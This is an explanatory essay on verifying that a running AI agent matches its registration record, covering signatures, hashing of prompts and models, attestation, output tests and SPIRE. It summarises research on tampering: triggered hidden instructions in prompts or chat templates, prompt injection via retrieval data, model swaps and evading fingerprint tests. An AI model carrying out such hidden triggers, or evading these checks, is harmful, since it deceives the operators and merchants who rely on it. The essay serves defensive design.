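# The Application Integrity Gap in AI Agent Identity

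## What registration proves and what it leaves unchecked

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with some independence, such as querying databases, calling other companies' services, placing orders and handing work to other agents. Now that agents from one organization deal with agents from another, engineers have started to give each agent a cryptographic identity, much as websites have certificates. They usually do this through registration, in which someone writes a record of the agent, an authority signs it, and the agent then signs its messages with a key named in the record. Anyone who later deals with the agent can confirm the key, but gets no proof that the program now running is the one in the record. This missing proof is the *application integrity gap*.

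Many agents do not have even this much. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and products, report that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords that several programs use.

### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a model, a large file of numbers ("weights") produced by training, which a computer uses to turn input text into output text. Ordinary program code feeds text to the model, carries out the actions its output calls for, and decides when to stop. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions in plain language that the code puts in front of every task. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a web search or a payment service. Many agents also keep a memory of notes and past conversations between sessions. The program runs on a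 host machine, although the model itself often sits with a separate company that sells access to it over the network. The *operator* is the party that runs the agent and controls the host.

Changing almost any of these parts can change what the agent does. Two agents with the same weights can act quite differently under different prompts, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that the configuration can change after an agent enrolls and before it acts. The stakes are higher than with a chatbot. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) note in *Who Governs the Machine?* that an agent executes whole sequences of steps without necessarily returning to a person in between, and that each tool call uses real access rights.

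### How registration works

Registration relies on two cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, likens that value to a fingerprint of the file. It is infeasible to find two files with the same hash, so anyone who has a prompt's hash can check whether a given text matches that prompt exactly. A digital signature is a value that one party computes from a message with a private key and that anyone else can check with the matching public key. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a signature serves to detect changes to the data and authenticate the signer. Both functions depend on the signer keeping the private key secret.

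The signed documents are called verifiable credentials. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the web standard for such documents, defines a credential as a set of claims that an issuer makes about someone or something, as in a driver's license. A verifiable credential adds cryptographic protection so that a reader can detect tampering and check who issued it. A registry is a system in which others can look up identifiers, public keys and notices of revoked credentials.

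With these pieces, registration goes as follows:

1. The developer or operator computes hashes of the parts that the record will fix, for instance *h*_code = H(program code) and *h*_prompt = H(system prompt). A part that is out of reach, such as a model on another company's servers, may appear by name only.
2. The operator's software generates a key pair, a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*.
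3. It assembles a record *R* = (agent's name, *h*_code, *h*_prompt, tools, model, *pk*).
4. The registry checks what it can and signs the record with its own private key: σ_R = Sign(*sk*_reg, *R*).

The signed entry is called the *registration record*. A part is *sealed* once the record holds its hash under the registry's signature, because nobody can then alter the entry without invalidating the signature. Sealing does not prevent changes to the files on the operator's machine.

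*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposed set of protocols for agents that work across organizations, describes a fairly complete registration process. A trusted component on the host, called the kernel, generates the key pair and drafts an "Agent Identity Card". A global registry then verifies the developer's signature, checks the hash of the code package, ties the card to a human operator through an ordinary login such as Google's or GitHub's, and signs the card. To get a false card, an attacker would need the developer's signing key, a matching code hash, the operator's login and the right deployment details. Other designs establish different facts. For example, registration in *MAGIQ* (2026) binds the agent's keys to a particular user and one of that user's devices, with its network address and port.

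Registration lets a stranger find out who vouched for the agent and be confident that nobody has tampered with the entry since.

### What a valid signature shows

Suppose a merchant receives a message *m* with a signature σ, apparently from a registered agent. The merchant's software looks up the agent's record *R* and computes Verify(*pk*_reg, *R*, σ_R). If this check passes, the registry signed the record. The software then takes the public key *pk* from the record and computes Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ). If this check also passes, someone with access to the private key *sk* signed exactly this message.

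A valid signature proves to the merchant only that the signer had access to the registered private key. Verify takes a public key, a message and a signature, and none of these depends on which program requested the signature. In Ed25519, the signature scheme InterSAGE uses, the signature is a deterministic function of the key and the message, so the registered agent and a different program with the same key produce identical signatures for the same message. The record does contain *h*_code, but the merchant cannot check it against the running code, which is in the memory of a machine the merchant cannot inspect. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that keys prove possession but do not guarantee the integrity of the execution logic, and they propose using zero-knowledge proofs to close this gap.

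Two repairs suggest themselves, and neither works. The merchant could send a random number, a nonce, and ask the agent to sign it. InterSAGE does this with a 32-byte nonce that expires after 60 seconds. The exchange defeats anyone who replays an old message, because it shows that the key is available at this moment, but a changed program can sign a nonce as easily as the original could. (Zou and colleagues call the exchange "mutual attestation". It is not remote attestation, which concerns software and comes up below.)

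The agent could instead state its own hashes and sign the statement. But the registered hashes are in the record, so a changed agent can copy them, and the merchant has only a signed claim. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that a valid signature shows that a given signer produced the payload, but not whether the claims inside are true or complete. Sporny and colleagues give the same warning about credentials in general.

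Many companies already issue short-lived certificates to the software running in their cloud services. These go a little further, since the issuer first checks some properties of the requesting process, but Otsuka and colleagues conclude that such a certificate authenticates the container and not its content.

### A purchasing agent in four situations

Lin and colleagues motivate their design with an agent that buys a laptop from a merchant's agent. Suppose the purchase is larger, and a school pays a contractor, the operator, to run the purchasing agent. The agent's registration record seals its program code, system prompt and tools, identifies the model, and lists a public key. One line of the prompt requires a staff member's approval for any order above $20,000. Some months later, a merchant receives a signed order for sixty laptops totaling $48,000. The merchant is the *relying party*,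 which must decide whether to trust the agent. The signature is valid, but any of the following may have happened.

- *The edited prompt.* The contractor, tired of waiting for the school to approve things, has deleted the approval rule. Nobody at the school has seen the order.
- *The cheaper model.* The contractor has pointed the program at a smaller model to save on fees. The school asked for sixteen laptops, and the smaller model misread the request and overlooked the approval rule, which is still in the prompt.
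- *The hijacked host.* An intruder has broken into the contractor's server and used the agent's key to sign an order for delivery to another address. Every registered file on the disk may be intact.
- *The unrecorded update.* The contractor has repaired a fault in the tool that reads price lists, tested the repair and installed it, but never told the registry. The school wants sixty laptops and a staff member approved them. The order is fine and the record is out of date.

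The merchant's calculation gives the same result every time because the key does not change. The record is useful only if someone compares it with the running agent, and even then a mismatch would not distinguish the honest update from the deleted rule, because both change the hash.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested attacks that change an agent's prompt or model. They simulated a group of organizations whose agents exchange requests, and ran 14 kinds of attack with five agent models, five wordings and three repetitions each. A panel of judge models decided whether each attack had failed. Every attempt to swap the model succeeded, both with no defenses and with checks of the agent's key and certificate. The substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo in every run, did its job normally, so its behavior gave no sign of the change. Prompt tampering failed 27% of the time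 without any defense, and only because some models refused to follow the altered prompts. Nguyen and Husain did not rerun that attack with the key and certificate checks on, but reasoned that a request with a valid key would pass them, which seems right. Once the system also compared the model and a hash of the prompt with the approved versions, it stopped both attacks every time.

In that last result, the checks always had truthful data because they ran in the same process as the simulated agents. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released, the agent's own host reports what it is running, and they acknowledge that the system cannot by itself detect false reports from a compromised host. In the example, the contractor controls the host, and a contractor willing to delete the approval rule may also be willing to falsify the report.

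The hijacked host also raises the question of where the key is stored. According to *AgentKernel* (2026), identity in existing agent frameworks is a name or an API key in the agent's configuration, where the application code can read it. An intruder who reaches a key stored that way can copy it and sign from anywhere. AgentKernel and InterSAGE both prevent this copying by moving the private key into a kernel, where the agent's code can request signatures without seeing the key. It is less clear how much this helps against an intruder who stays on the machine and sends requests through the agent's own program. Zou and colleagues allow their attacker to control the agent's logic, and assume that the kernel never signs without authorization. But a purchasing agent is authorized to sign orders for laptops, so that assumption may not stop an intruder from placing one.

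### What a solution has to show

For the merchant to rely on the record, the evidence that comes with an order has to establish four things together.

1. The parts are right. A *measurement* is a hash of software or data that some component takes when the software loads or while it runs, and a *reference value* is the measurement that the relying party expects, here the one in the registration record. The two must agree for every part that the record seals.
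2. The measured agent is running now. Evidence about a file on disk, or about yesterday's process, is not enough. The merchant needs *freshness*, the assurance that the evidence was new for this request and not a replay, and the agent must stay unchanged until it has finished acting.
3. The key belongs to the measured agent alone. Otherwise the contractor can keep an untouched copy of the registered agent on one machine to produce good evidence, while an altered copy on another machine signs the orders.
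4. The evidence covers this request and this reply. Otherwise someone can attach genuine evidence to an answer that came from elsewhere.

*Runtime integrity* means that the running agent matches the one in the registration record and continues to match it while it acts. An edited prompt, a cheaper model or an unrecorded update would fail a check of the agent's components. A hijacked host can pass that check but fail a check of the agent's key, so hashing the files more often would not catch it.

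Two technologies can produce evidence that does not rest on the operator's word. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program from everything else on its machine and can sign a measurement of that program. According to ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the aim is that users do not have to trust the host's operating system. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a short proof that a computation was done correctly that reveals nothing else about the private inputs.

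*Remote attestation* lets a party elsewhere check a signed report on what software a machine is running. For a TEE, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks for the relying party: the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer, the measurement matches the trusted one, and the nonce is fresh. These checks bear on the first requirement but only part of the second, because they concern the software at launch. Tying the report to the agent's key and to a particular order takes further design.

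In zero-knowledge systems, a *zkVM* is a virtual machine that runs an ordinary program and produces a proof of the run, and a *program commitment* is a short value that identifies the exact program the proof is about. The second requirement is a problem here too. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives the example of a proof that some code satisfies a safety property. A relying party that receives the proof still has no assurance that the agent it is dealing with is running that code.

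### Whether the registered agent was safe

Evidence that met all four requirements would show that the purchasing agent is the registered one, but not that the registered agent is any good. If the contractor had left the approval rule out of the prompt before registration, the order for sixty laptops would arrive without approval and still meet every requirement for evidence. *WebAgents* (2026), which describes signed packages of agent behavior, makes the same distinction. A valid signature binds content to a key but does not establish that the signer is trustworthy or that the workflow is safe. Judging the agent is harder if the contractor keeps its code private. Attestation can show the merchant that a particular piece of code ran, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that attestation alone cannot convince an outsider that the code has any given trust property.

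In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent reads. A web page with a planted instruction can misdirect the purchasing agent even when the agent's code, prompt, tools and model all match the record. In Nguyen and Husain's tests, 51% of injection attacks failed with no defenses, and 52% failed with every blocking check switched on. They treat injection as a separate problem, and Zou and colleagues also put it outside the scope of their protocol.

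An agent can also improve and stop matching its record, as this one did when the contractor repaired its price-list tool. A merchant who insists on a match would rightly turn that order away, because an outsider cannot tell a repair from sabotage. A match would let the merchant rely on whatever scrutiny the registered version received. If the school tested that version for a month before approving it, those tests apply to the order for sixty laptops only if the same version placed it.

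## What a registration record covers

The parts listed in the registration record determine whether the agent that ordered the laptops counts as the version the school tested. If the record covers only the program code, the contractor can rewrite the prompt and the agent will still match. If it covers everything, even correcting a typo produces a mismatch. Designers disagree about which parts to include. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), a study of whether tests catch changes to deployed agents, Su, Xiang and colleagues hash six parts: the model, the system prompt, the tools, the retrieval data, the software dependencies and the code that edits the model's output. Nguyen and Husain put the approved model, the tools and a hash of the prompt in the agent's signed token, but leave out the program binary, its container and the host. The Agent Identity Card of Zou and colleagues covers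 the code package but has no entry for the model or the prompt.

### The parts and who holds them

| Part | What a record can seal | Who holds the part | When it legitimately changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program binary or container image | Hash of the file or image | Operator | Every release, including library patches |
| Model weights | Hash of the files, or only a name if another company runs the model | Operator or model company | Rarely for a file; at the company's discretion for a hosted model |
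| System prompt | Hash of the text or of its template | Operator | From several times a month to a few times a year |
| Tool definitions | Hash of names, descriptions and argument formats | Operator or outside tool provider | With releases |
| Retrieval data | Hash of a snapshot | Operator or outside sources | Daily or faster |
| Sampling settings | The values themselves | Operator, within the model company's limits | Seldom |
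| Chat template | Hash of the template | Whoever runs the model | With the model |
| Memory | Hash of the starting state | Operator | Every session |

Operators often ship an agent as a container image, an archive that holds the program and the libraries it needs. A single hash covers the whole image, including the prompt if it is a file inside. If the program instead loads the prompt from a database at startup, the contractor can delete the approval rule without changing the image or its hash.

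Hashing the weights works when the operator runs the model on its own machines. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, lists the model's hash, architecture and version tag among the static parts that rarely change, which is reasonable for a file on disk. When another company runs the model, the record holds only a name, and the company can change the model without changing the name. Su and colleagues cite earlier research in which a commercial service's behavior changed substantially within months while its name stayed the same. The design in *VET Your Agent* (2025) partly addresses this by recording, along with the model's name and network address, the data an outsider needs to check the model's replies, such as a notary's public key.

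The system prompt is short and easy to hash, but someone has to decide which text counts as the prompt. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, captured the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, sent to its model. To compare releases, they had to mask five values, including the date, the installation folder and the operating system's kernel version. If a registration record hashes the finished prompt, date included, the hash stops matching when the date changes. Hashing a template with a blank for the date avoids this, but lets the operator choose what goes in the blanks. That hardly matters for a date, but if the approval rule has a blank for the name of the person who approves orders, the contractor can fill in its own name and the template's hash will still match.

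Tool definitions are also text that the model reads and acts on, so a record that covers only the system prompt misses much of that text. In the latest Claude Code release that Paixão and colleagues captured, tool definitions made up 77% of the characters in the request and the system prompt only 13%. Hashing a definition does not guarantee what the tool does. The program's hash can cover a local tool's code, but a tool on someone else's server can change its behavior without changing its definition. Zou and colleagues therefore hash the code of "skills", packages that the agent installs locally, but only the interface of outside tools. Nguyen and Husain identify a local tool by its module and function name, so a rewritten function under the old name would presumably pass the check.

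Retrieval data are the documents that an agent looks up as it works, here the merchants' price lists. A hash of these lists stops matching them once a merchant changes a price, so it is more useful for the record to seal the retrieval policy, meaning which sources the agent may consult and how it picks passages from them. Su and colleagues hash this policy and identify the documents by a snapshot number.

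Sampling settings are values such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The chat template combines the system prompt, the user's request and earlier replies into the one string that the model processes. Both are small and easy to record, but also easy to forget. Su and colleagues left them out of the parts they hashed, and changing either one altered the model's answers while every hash still matched.

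Memory is different because it changes whenever the agent works. *AgentDID* (2026) describes a check at each interaction instead of at registration. The verifying party hashes its copy of the conversation, the agent hashes its own copy and signs the hash, and the two hashes should match. This detects an agent that has lost its context, for example after a restart. The check works because both parties took part in the conversation. The merchant has no copy of the notes the purchasing agent kept from dealing with other merchants, so it has nothing to compare them with. A registration record can seal the code that writes to memory and perhaps a rule that memory starts empty, but not what the agent stores later.

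### Why a harmless rewording changes the hash

A hash function takes bytes as input, and the same content can be written as bytes in many ways. Two programs might write one tool setting as `{"limit":20000,"currency":"USD"}` and `{"currency":"USD","limit":20000}`. Most software would treat these as equal, but their hashes would differ. Designers therefore apply *canonical serialization* before hashing. Its rules give each piece of data exactly one form as bytes, for instance by sorting field names, dropping optional spaces and writing numbers in one way. The record then holds H(canon(*x*)) instead of H(*x*), and anyone who applies the same rules to the same data gets the same hash. Su and colleagues hash each part this way.

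Canonical serialization removes differences in format but not in wording. "Get staff approval for orders above $20,000" and "Orders above $20,000 need staff approval" remain different strings, and about half the bits of their SHA-256 hashes will differ. The hash also doesn't show how large a change was, so changing a comma and deleting a rule both produce a complete mismatch. Su and colleagues tested this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 120 tasks. After they paraphrased the system prompt, the hash check failed every time, although all the agent's decisions stayed the same. A minor update to a software library had the same effect.

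Looser rules that ignore rewording would need a program, presumably a language model, to judge when two prompts mean the same thing, and an attacker could look for wordings that fool it. Small edits can also matter a great deal. Changing $20,000 to $200,000 adds one character and would let the order for sixty laptops through without approval. Su and colleagues prefer to treat a mismatch as notice of a change that a person must review, which seems safer but takes reviewers' time.

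### InterSAGE's identity card

Zou and colleagues define their Agent Identity Card (AIC) with one formula:

AIC = Sign_GAR(DID_agent ‖ *K*_pub ‖ *S*_max)

Sign_GAR is a signature made with the root key of the Global Agent Registry (GAR), and ‖ joins the three fields into one message. DID_agent is the agent's identifier, which the system derives from the developer, the code package and the deployment context. *K*_pub is the agent's public key. *S*_max is the largest set of permissions the agent may ever use.

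According to Zou and colleagues, the card binds four dimensions, each controlled by a different party. The first is the developer, who enrolls with the registry and signs at build time. The second is the code package, whose hash comes from the build system. The third is the human operator, who logs in during setup. The fourth is the context (customer account, environment and region), which the platform operator supplies and any child agent inherits. When the registry issues the card, it checks the first three and records the fourth.

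In their introduction, Zou and colleagues claim that an attacker who compromises the operator's deployment cannot substitute a different code package, because each dimension carries its own signature. The rest of the paper supports only the weaker claim that an attacker without the developer's key cannot obtain a new card for a different package. The attacker also cannot raise *S*_max, because two agents that open a session get only the permissions that both their cards allow. Altered code therefore gains no more access than the original had, but that access already includes placing orders.

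The protocol does not stop the attacker from running different code under the existing card. If someone changes the purchasing agent's program on the contractor's server a week after registration, the card remains unexpired and unrevoked, and the agent can still sign a nonce. The identifier in the card still derives from the original package, and no step compares that package with the program in memory. Separate signatures for the four dimensions would not help, because they would all cover the package as it was at issuance.

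The kernel runs beside the agent and could inspect it. Its duties include guarding the key, verifying cards and keeping child agents within their parent's permissions, but not hashing the program that asks for a signature. Zou and colleagues offer three tiers of key protection, and even the strongest, which keeps the key inside a TEE, leaves the agent's own code outside. Their threat model lets the attacker control the agent's logic, so the design has to handle a substituted program, yet the kernel would sign for it as it did for the original.

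Skills have the same weakness. The credential for a skill contains a hash of its code, but none of the four checks that Zou and colleagues prescribe when one agent discovers another involves recomputing that hash. The checks cover the issuer's signature, the agent named in the credential, the permissions, and the expiry or revocation status.

One fix would be for the kernel to hash the agent's program as it loads and refuse to sign if the hash differs from the registered value. But the kernel runs on the contractor's machine, so the merchant would need a reason to trust it. Zou and colleagues leave the kernel's implementation to a companion paper.

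### When the agent changes

A strict record causes a problem in the case of the contractor's unrecorded repair of the price-list tool. Suppose the record holds separate hashes for the code, prompt, tool definitions and model, and the merchant can reliably compare them with the running agent. Only *h*_code would differ, because the repair changed the tool's code and not its description, but the merchant would still refuse the order.

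Separate hashes at least narrow the problem, because the merchant can confirm that the prompt containing the approval rule is the registered one. That is not enough to accept the order, since new code could skip the approval step regardless of the prompt.

To get the order accepted, the contractor has to register the new version. It hashes the new package, submits a new record *R*′, obtains the registry's signature and has the old record marked as superseded. If the contractor could register any version it liked, it could register one whose prompt lacks the approval rule, and the running agent would still match its record. The school, or a reviewer it trusts, therefore has to approve each new version. Separate hashes reduce the reviewer's work, because only the code that changed needs to be examined.

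*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer et al., 2025) borrows its approach to versions from registries of ordinary software packages. Its prototype registry stores the description of each version under its hash and never alters it. A separate append-only log marks versions as active, deprecated, retired or revoked, with a date and a reason, and the registry should not direct anyone to a retired or revoked version. Test results attach to one version's hash, so the school's month of testing would stay with the old version and the repaired one would start with no results.

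Old records remain a risk because their signatures stay valid. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, gives each skill a version number that can only increase, and the software rejects an older version once it has encountered a newer one. A skill also can't change during a session. If the agent proposes an edit, a person must approve it, and the edited skill must be verified again before the next session. Under these rules, the purchasing agent would finish an order with the same version it started with.

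Software can prevent honest lapses like the contractor's. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes an installer that recomputes the hash of each file it fetches from a registry and aborts if the hash is wrong. With this installer, the repaired tool could not have gone live until the registry had its hash. A contractor who copies the file over by hand would still bypass the check.

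The work of keeping a record current depends on how often the agent changes. In Paixão and colleagues' data, 29% of releases altered the instructions or tool definitions, which works out to about seven changes a month for each agent. A record that also sealed the code would need a new version for every release, roughly two dozen a month. Some changes are quickly reversed. One release of Claude Code replaced 18 tool definitions with a single search tool, and the next restored them a day later. Prompts for chat assistants change less often, but by more each time. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, compared 12 dated prompts that Anthropic published for its Sonnet models and counted an average of 1,319 words added or removed from one prompt to the next. Recent prompts of this kind are about 3,000 words long.

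Those products have large teams. The instruction files that programmers write for coding agents in their own projects seem to change less. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) covers 448 of them, most with few edits and a single maintainer. *Agent READMEs* (2025) reports that edits to such files come days apart and mostly add a little text. The instructions for a purchasing agent that serves one school are probably closer to these, so reviewing each new version may be manageable.

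A registration record can instead cover less. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes a directory in which an agent registers its protocol, identifier, capability, provider, version number and certificate, and renews the registration periodically. None of the required fields is a hash of the code, prompt or model. The registration would remain valid after the contractor's repair, with at most a change from version 2.1.0 to 2.1.1. It would also remain valid after the prompt edit and the switch to a cheaper model, even if the contractor left the version number unchanged.

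A record can be strict about some parts of an agent and looser about others. For the purchasing agent, it makes sense to seal the prompt, the tool definitions and, where the weights are available, the model, because the approval rule depends on them. The program code changes more often, so the record could list several approved hashes to give the contractor a few days to move its machines to a new version. Until the registry withdraws the old hash, though, the merchant will also accept orders from the version with the broken price-list tool.

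## Output tests and reports from the agent's own host

Two checks on a running agent need no special hardware or heavy cryptography. The school or the merchant can send the agent test questions and judge the answers, or it can ask the contractor's machine to report what it is running and compare that report with the registration record.

### Judging an agent by its answers

The school tested the purchasing agent for a month before approving it. The school could rerun some of those tests every week and infer from unchanged results that the agent had not changed. Su and colleagues built a benchmark, DIB-Bench, to measure how often that inference is wrong.

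The experiment starts with an agent whose six parts have known hashes and alters one part at a time. The six alterations are a different model, an unauthorized override in the system prompt, tool descriptions rewritten to make a restricted tool look safe, override text planted in the retrieval data, changed software dependencies, and edits to the model's text after it is generated. The unaltered agent and the six altered ones each answer 120 made-up tasks, including policy decisions, choices between tools and refusals to reveal a secret. Repeating this for three pairs of models with three random seeds each gives 7 × 120 × 9 = 7,560 scored answers.

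Two sets of fixed rules and two language models then judged the answers. The stricter set also penalized answers in the wrong format. GPT-5-nano is a small OpenAI model from 2025.

| Evaluator | Accepts from the unaltered agent | Accepts from the altered agents (mean) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 97.6% | 88.6% | 9.0 points |
| Strict rules | 85.4% | 73.1% | 12.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 99.9% | 89.3% | 10.6 points |
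| GPT-5-nano as judge | 99.7% | 94.1% | 5.6 points |

Su and colleagues conclude from the middle column that stronger evaluators are worse at detecting tampering, since they pass more altered agents. But a relying party cares more about the difference in the last column, which shows no steady trend. Qwen3-8B separates altered from unaltered agents slightly better than the standard rules do, and GPT-5-nano separates them worst. The claim about stronger judges therefore rests mostly on one small model. The firmer result is that no evaluator separated the agents well. The judges were deciding whether an answer was good, and most of the alterations left the answers good.

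Asking the judge to look for tampering directly did not help. When Su and colleagues told GPT-5-nano to flag outputs that seemed to come from a system departing from its declared policy, it flagged 54.0% of the unaltered agent's outputs and 52.6% of those from the agent with the edited prompt. Raising the pass mark did not help either. At 90%, four of the six altered agents still passed under the standard rules. The strict rules rejected all six, but they also rejected the unaltered agent.

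Tests detected a change when a question touched the affected behavior. The agent with modified output text failed every question about secrets, and the agent with rewritten tool descriptions dropped to 64% on questions about choosing tools. So the school would expose the deleted approval rule with a single trial order for $25,000. This case is easy because the school knows which rule it cares about.

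A contractor's switch to a cheaper model is harder to detect. When Su and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-14B with the 7B version, which has half as many parameters, the standard rules accepted every answer. Replacing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B raised the acceptance rate from 92.8% to 100%. A larger downgrade, from 7 billion parameters to 1.5 billion, lowered acceptance to 85.6% under the standard rules and 38.3% under the strict ones. On 16 multi-step banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, the 1.5B model solved four and the declared model solved seven.

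Fingerprinting tries to identify the model itself by asking questions that different models tend to answer differently, then matching the answers to known models. With 40 such questions, Su and colleagues named the right model among three candidates 76.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. This suggests that behavior carries a weak identity signal, although Otsuka and colleagues argue that it cannot serve as one at all, because an agent may act differently on the same prompt from one run to the next. Even two models that differed more than fourfold in size gave byte-for-byte identical answers to 37.5% of the questions. A merchant that relied on the test would misjudge the model almost one time in four, and would not detect an edited prompt running on the right model. A contractor who recognized the 40 questions could also forward them to the registered model and use a cheaper one for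 everything else.

### A limit on every output test

Su and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for any evaluator. Let A be the registered agent and B the altered one, and let the tester draw questions *x* at random from a distribution *D*. Language models usually choose words partly by chance, so each agent has a probability distribution over possible answers to *x*. The total variation distance, TV(A(*x*), B(*x*)), is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two agents assign to any one set of answers. It is 0 if they behave identically on that question and 1 if their answers never overlap. Its average over the questions is

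ε = E_{*x*∼*D*}[TV(A(*x*), B(*x*))].

For every test that looks at *N* independent question-and-answer pairs,

|Pr[test flags B] − Pr[test flags A]| ≤ *N*ε.

The distribution of a single pair from A is at distance ε from that of a single pair from B, so the distributions of *N* independent pairs are at distance at most *N*ε. The test's verdict depends only on those pairs, so the chance of a flag differs between A and B by at most *N*ε.

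Suppose an altered purchasing agent changes the delivery address on one order in a thousand, at random, and otherwise behaves exactly like the registered one. Then ε = 0.001. With *N* = 100 trial orders the bound is 0.1, so any test is at most ten percentage points more likely to flag the altered agent than the registered one. A tester who checks every address comes close to that limit, because the chance of at least one wrong address in 100 orders is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 trial orders.

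Su and colleagues also give a guarantee in the other direction. If ε is above zero, some test separates the agents with an error rate below δ once *N* reaches (2/ε²) ln(2/δ), which is about 7.4 million pairs for ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. The address example needs far fewer pairs, because an honest agent never makes that mistake. The guarantee assumes that the tester knows which answers to count, which requires some idea of what the alteration does.

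If ε = 0, the bound is zero for every *N*, so asking more questions doesn't help. This can happen in practice because ε depends on the tester's questions, not on the orders the agent will later handle. An alteration that affects the agent only when a particular merchant is named has ε = 0 on any test set that omits that merchant, even if the agent mishandles every real order to it.

### A prompt with a trigger

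Su and colleagues built an agent of this kind by adding an instruction to the system prompt that took effect only when a certain token appeared in the user's input. On the 120 ordinary tasks, the altered agent (running Qwen2.5-7B) made the same decision as the unaltered one every time. On 58 questions containing the token, 81.0% of its outputs were harmful, meaning it approved things the policy forbade or revealed the secret. A second run with a different random seed gave 79%.

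Identical decisions on 120 tasks do not establish that ε was exactly zero, since the wording of the answers may have changed. But an evaluator that scored only decisions could not have detected a difference. A tester who suspects a trigger can search for it, but if a fraction ρ of all inputs activate it, the search takes at least 1/ρ questions on average. The attacker chooses ρ, and a trigger of ten random letters has about 141 trillion possibilities.

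The harm rate on triggered questions was 48.3% with Llama-3.1-8B and 100% with Qwen2.5-14B. Su and colleagues infer that more capable models carry out hidden instructions more reliably, which is plausible, but three models are little evidence for it. All the agents in the study ran open models of 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. The percentages may not transfer to the leading commercial models, which are much larger, but the bound does not depend on model size.

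Comparing hashes detected the triggered prompt without any test questions, because the prompt's hash had changed. Su and colleagues then moved the same instruction into the chat template, one of the parts they had left unhashed. The hashes matched, the ordinary tasks went as before, and 86.2% of the outputs on triggered questions were harmful. Simpler changes to unhashed parts also affected the answers. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 altered a third of them, and inserting a directive through the template altered 77.5%. Adding the template's hash to the list would expose changes to the template, but not to other unhashed parts.

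The hash comparison caught all six kinds of tampering in the main study because the researchers' own software computed the hashes and reported them correctly. Su and colleagues' experiments excluded attackers who can forge the list.

### Challenges at the time of the request

Weekly tests also leave a gap, because the agent that passed on Monday may not be the one that sends an order on Thursday. A verifier can narrow this gap with a challenge, a fresh question that the agent must answer before the order goes ahead.

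In *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), a website uses a random seed to generate a small world of entities and attributes, then asks a question about it in ordinary language. The site computes the correct answer from this world and keeps it private. Because each question is new, a recorded answer is useless, and a correct reply is evidence that a language model took part. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) reverses the usual CAPTCHA by testing whether the other party is a capable agent. Any verifier can give the test to a stranger without prior enrollment. The paper presents the test as a complement to identity protocols, which seems right. The purchasing agent would pass both tests whether or not the contractor had deleted the approval rule.

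*AgentDID* has an issuer challenge a specific agent before granting a credential that names its model. The issuer sends a new prompt and checks the reply for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the model's software adds to its text and that anyone with the public detection parameter can find. This can confirm that the named model produced the reply, provided its maker watermarks the output. The contractor can still switch models after receiving the credential, or it could pass the issuer's prompt to the named model and use another for its real work.

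Then, at each interaction, the other party can send a "readiness probe". One example asks the agent to summarize a text, look up the date with one tool and compute the text's SHA-256 hash with another, all before a deadline. A good reply shows that the agent is online, can follow instructions and can reach its tools, and the delay gives a rough idea of how busy it is. The security proof in *AgentDID* defines readiness as behavior that an outsider can observe, so any program that does the job is ready, including one with a rewritten prompt. The agent signs its reply with its registered key, so the reply and the order come from holders of the same key, but more than one program can hold that key.

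### How SPIRE identifies a program

A host's report comes from inspecting the software directly instead of guessing from its behavior. Companies rely on these reports when they issue short-lived certificates to their cloud software, so that a payroll database, for example, can identify which of several thousand programs is requesting access. SPIFFE is an open standard for giving programs identities, and SPIRE is the software that usually implements it. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block already runs agents with SPIFFE identities in production.

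SPIRE has a central server, which signs certificates, and a helper program on every machine. (Its documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.) SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a process along these lines:

1. An administrator writes a registration entry on the server. The entry names an identity, the machines where the program may run, and a set of *selectors*, which are properties the program must have.
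2. When the helper starts, it proves to the server which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, for example, it passes along an identity document from Amazon, and the server checks this with Amazon.
3. A program asks the helper for its identity. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, and then collects facts about that process, such as its user account, its file path or the container it runs in.
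4. The helper compares these facts with the entries it has received from the server. If the process has every selector that an entry requires, the helper gives it the matching certificate, which expires after a short time.

SPIRE calls steps 2 and 3 attestation, although no processor signs a measurement of the program. The helper never relies on the program's own claims. SPIFFE's book *Solving the bottom turtle* warns that any selector is insecure if the program can manipulate its value.

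Selectors can include a hash. The book's example entry requires a particular group of programs, a particular label on the container image and a particular SHA sum. If the contractor's entry pinned the image this way, the repaired price-list tool would produce a new image, and the helper would not issue a certificate until an administrator updated the entry. SPIRE can also read a container's environment variables, the settings that a program receives at startup, so an entry could fix the model's name if the program reads it from there. Of the designs described so far, this one comes closest to comparing a running program with its registration record.

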